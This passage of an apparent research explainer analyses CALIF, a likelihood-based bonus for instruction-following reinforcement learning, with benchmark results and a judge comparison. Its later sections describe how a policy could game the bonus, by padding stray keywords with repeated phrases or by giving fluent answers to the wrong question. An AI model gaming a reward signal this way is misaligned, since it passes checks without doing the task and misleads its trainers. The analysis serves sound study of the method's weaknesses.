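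As with IntentCheck, some of the lost compliance consisted of useless passes. But the bonus also weakens the incentive to meet a difficult constraint. With five constraints, meeting the last one normally adds 0.2 to the reward. If meeting it requires wording unusual enough to lose the bonus, the reward rises by only 0.1.

On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, models trained with CALIF beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with IF-RLVR did so in 14. Some of CALIF's gains were substantial. Tülu 3 8B, for example, met every criterion on 32.9% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 27.7%. However, three of the five exceptions were on ComplexBench's usefulness score, and the two improvements on that score were 0.6 points or less. CALIF seems to have made the models better at following instructions in general but left the usefulness of their answers about the same.

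Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with the judge's bonus described earlier, which was worth the same 0.1. They used two judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the model from before training. Each cell gives constraint satisfaction on IFBench, followed by the quality rating.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8%, 5.23 | 43.3%, 4.95 |
| Untrained policy as judge | 28.1%, 4.64 | 39.3%, 5.23 |
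| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9%, 5.43 | 41.0%, 5.32 |

The judges' bonuses led to higher quality ratings in three of four cases, as expected, since training used the evaluation's own rating prompt. With the other three benchmarks included, CALIF had the best score on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B.

This doesn't show that likelihood is a better signal than a judge's rating. CALIF sets its bounds for each prompt, while each judge used one threshold for all prompts. The preference-model bonus has the same weakness. The comparison would be fairer if the judge's threshold for each prompt came from the reference model's answer to it. The test also didn't include IntentCheck.

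CALIF clearly takes less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass of the reference model over each answer, without generating text. Writing the two reference answers for each of the 95,373 prompts adds about 6% to the number of answers generated in a four-epoch run with eight answers per prompt. CALIF also worked without a KL penalty, and dropping the penalty saves as many reference-model passes as CALIF adds.

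### When likelihood is a poor guide to quality

Some constraints require text that nobody would write otherwise, such as an emoji after every sentence or every Nth word in French. Even a good answer that meets such a constraint has a low likelihood as a reply to the request alone. The lower bound is meant to allow for this, because the reference model wrote y₀ under the same constraint. But the models met IFBench's constraints only 27% of the time before training. If the reference model failed to meet the constraint, y₀ is ordinary prose and sets a bound that no compliant answer might be able to reach. CALIF would then give good and empty compliant answers the same reward, r without a bonus.

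An average over tokens can also miss a fluent answer to the wrong question. The reference model predicts each token from the ones before it, so once a letter has started to discuss another order, the rest is no longer surprising. If 5 tokens in 100 have a log-probability of −8 and the others −1, the average is −1.35, which would earn the bonus in the shop example. The average is better at catching text that is strange throughout, like a list of keywords. It does not measure factual accuracy, since a confident error can be as predictable as the truth.

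A policy might also learn to stay within the bounds by mixing strange text with repetition. If 18 tokens in 100 are stray keywords with a log-probability of −8 and the rest repeat a phrase at −0.05, the average is −1.48, again within the bounds. The run with Qwen3-1.7B shows no sign of this, since 69.8% of two-token sequences were distinct, almost as many as before training. A longer run or a more capable policy might still produce such a mixture.

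The method also depends on a reference model that already answers requests well. Yoon and colleagues state this as a premise of the upper bound, and all five of their configurations started from post-trained models. A base model may continue a request with something other than an answer, so the likelihoods it assigns would be a poor standard. Even a good reference model limits what CALIF can teach, because an answer that is better for containing a specific, unexpected fact is less predictable than a generic one and may fall below the lower bound.

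The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, and the average quality rating before training was only 4.51 out of 10. Larger models meet more constraints from the start, so their reference answers would set more realistic lower bounds. Larger models may also be better at finding text that has a high likelihood but little content.
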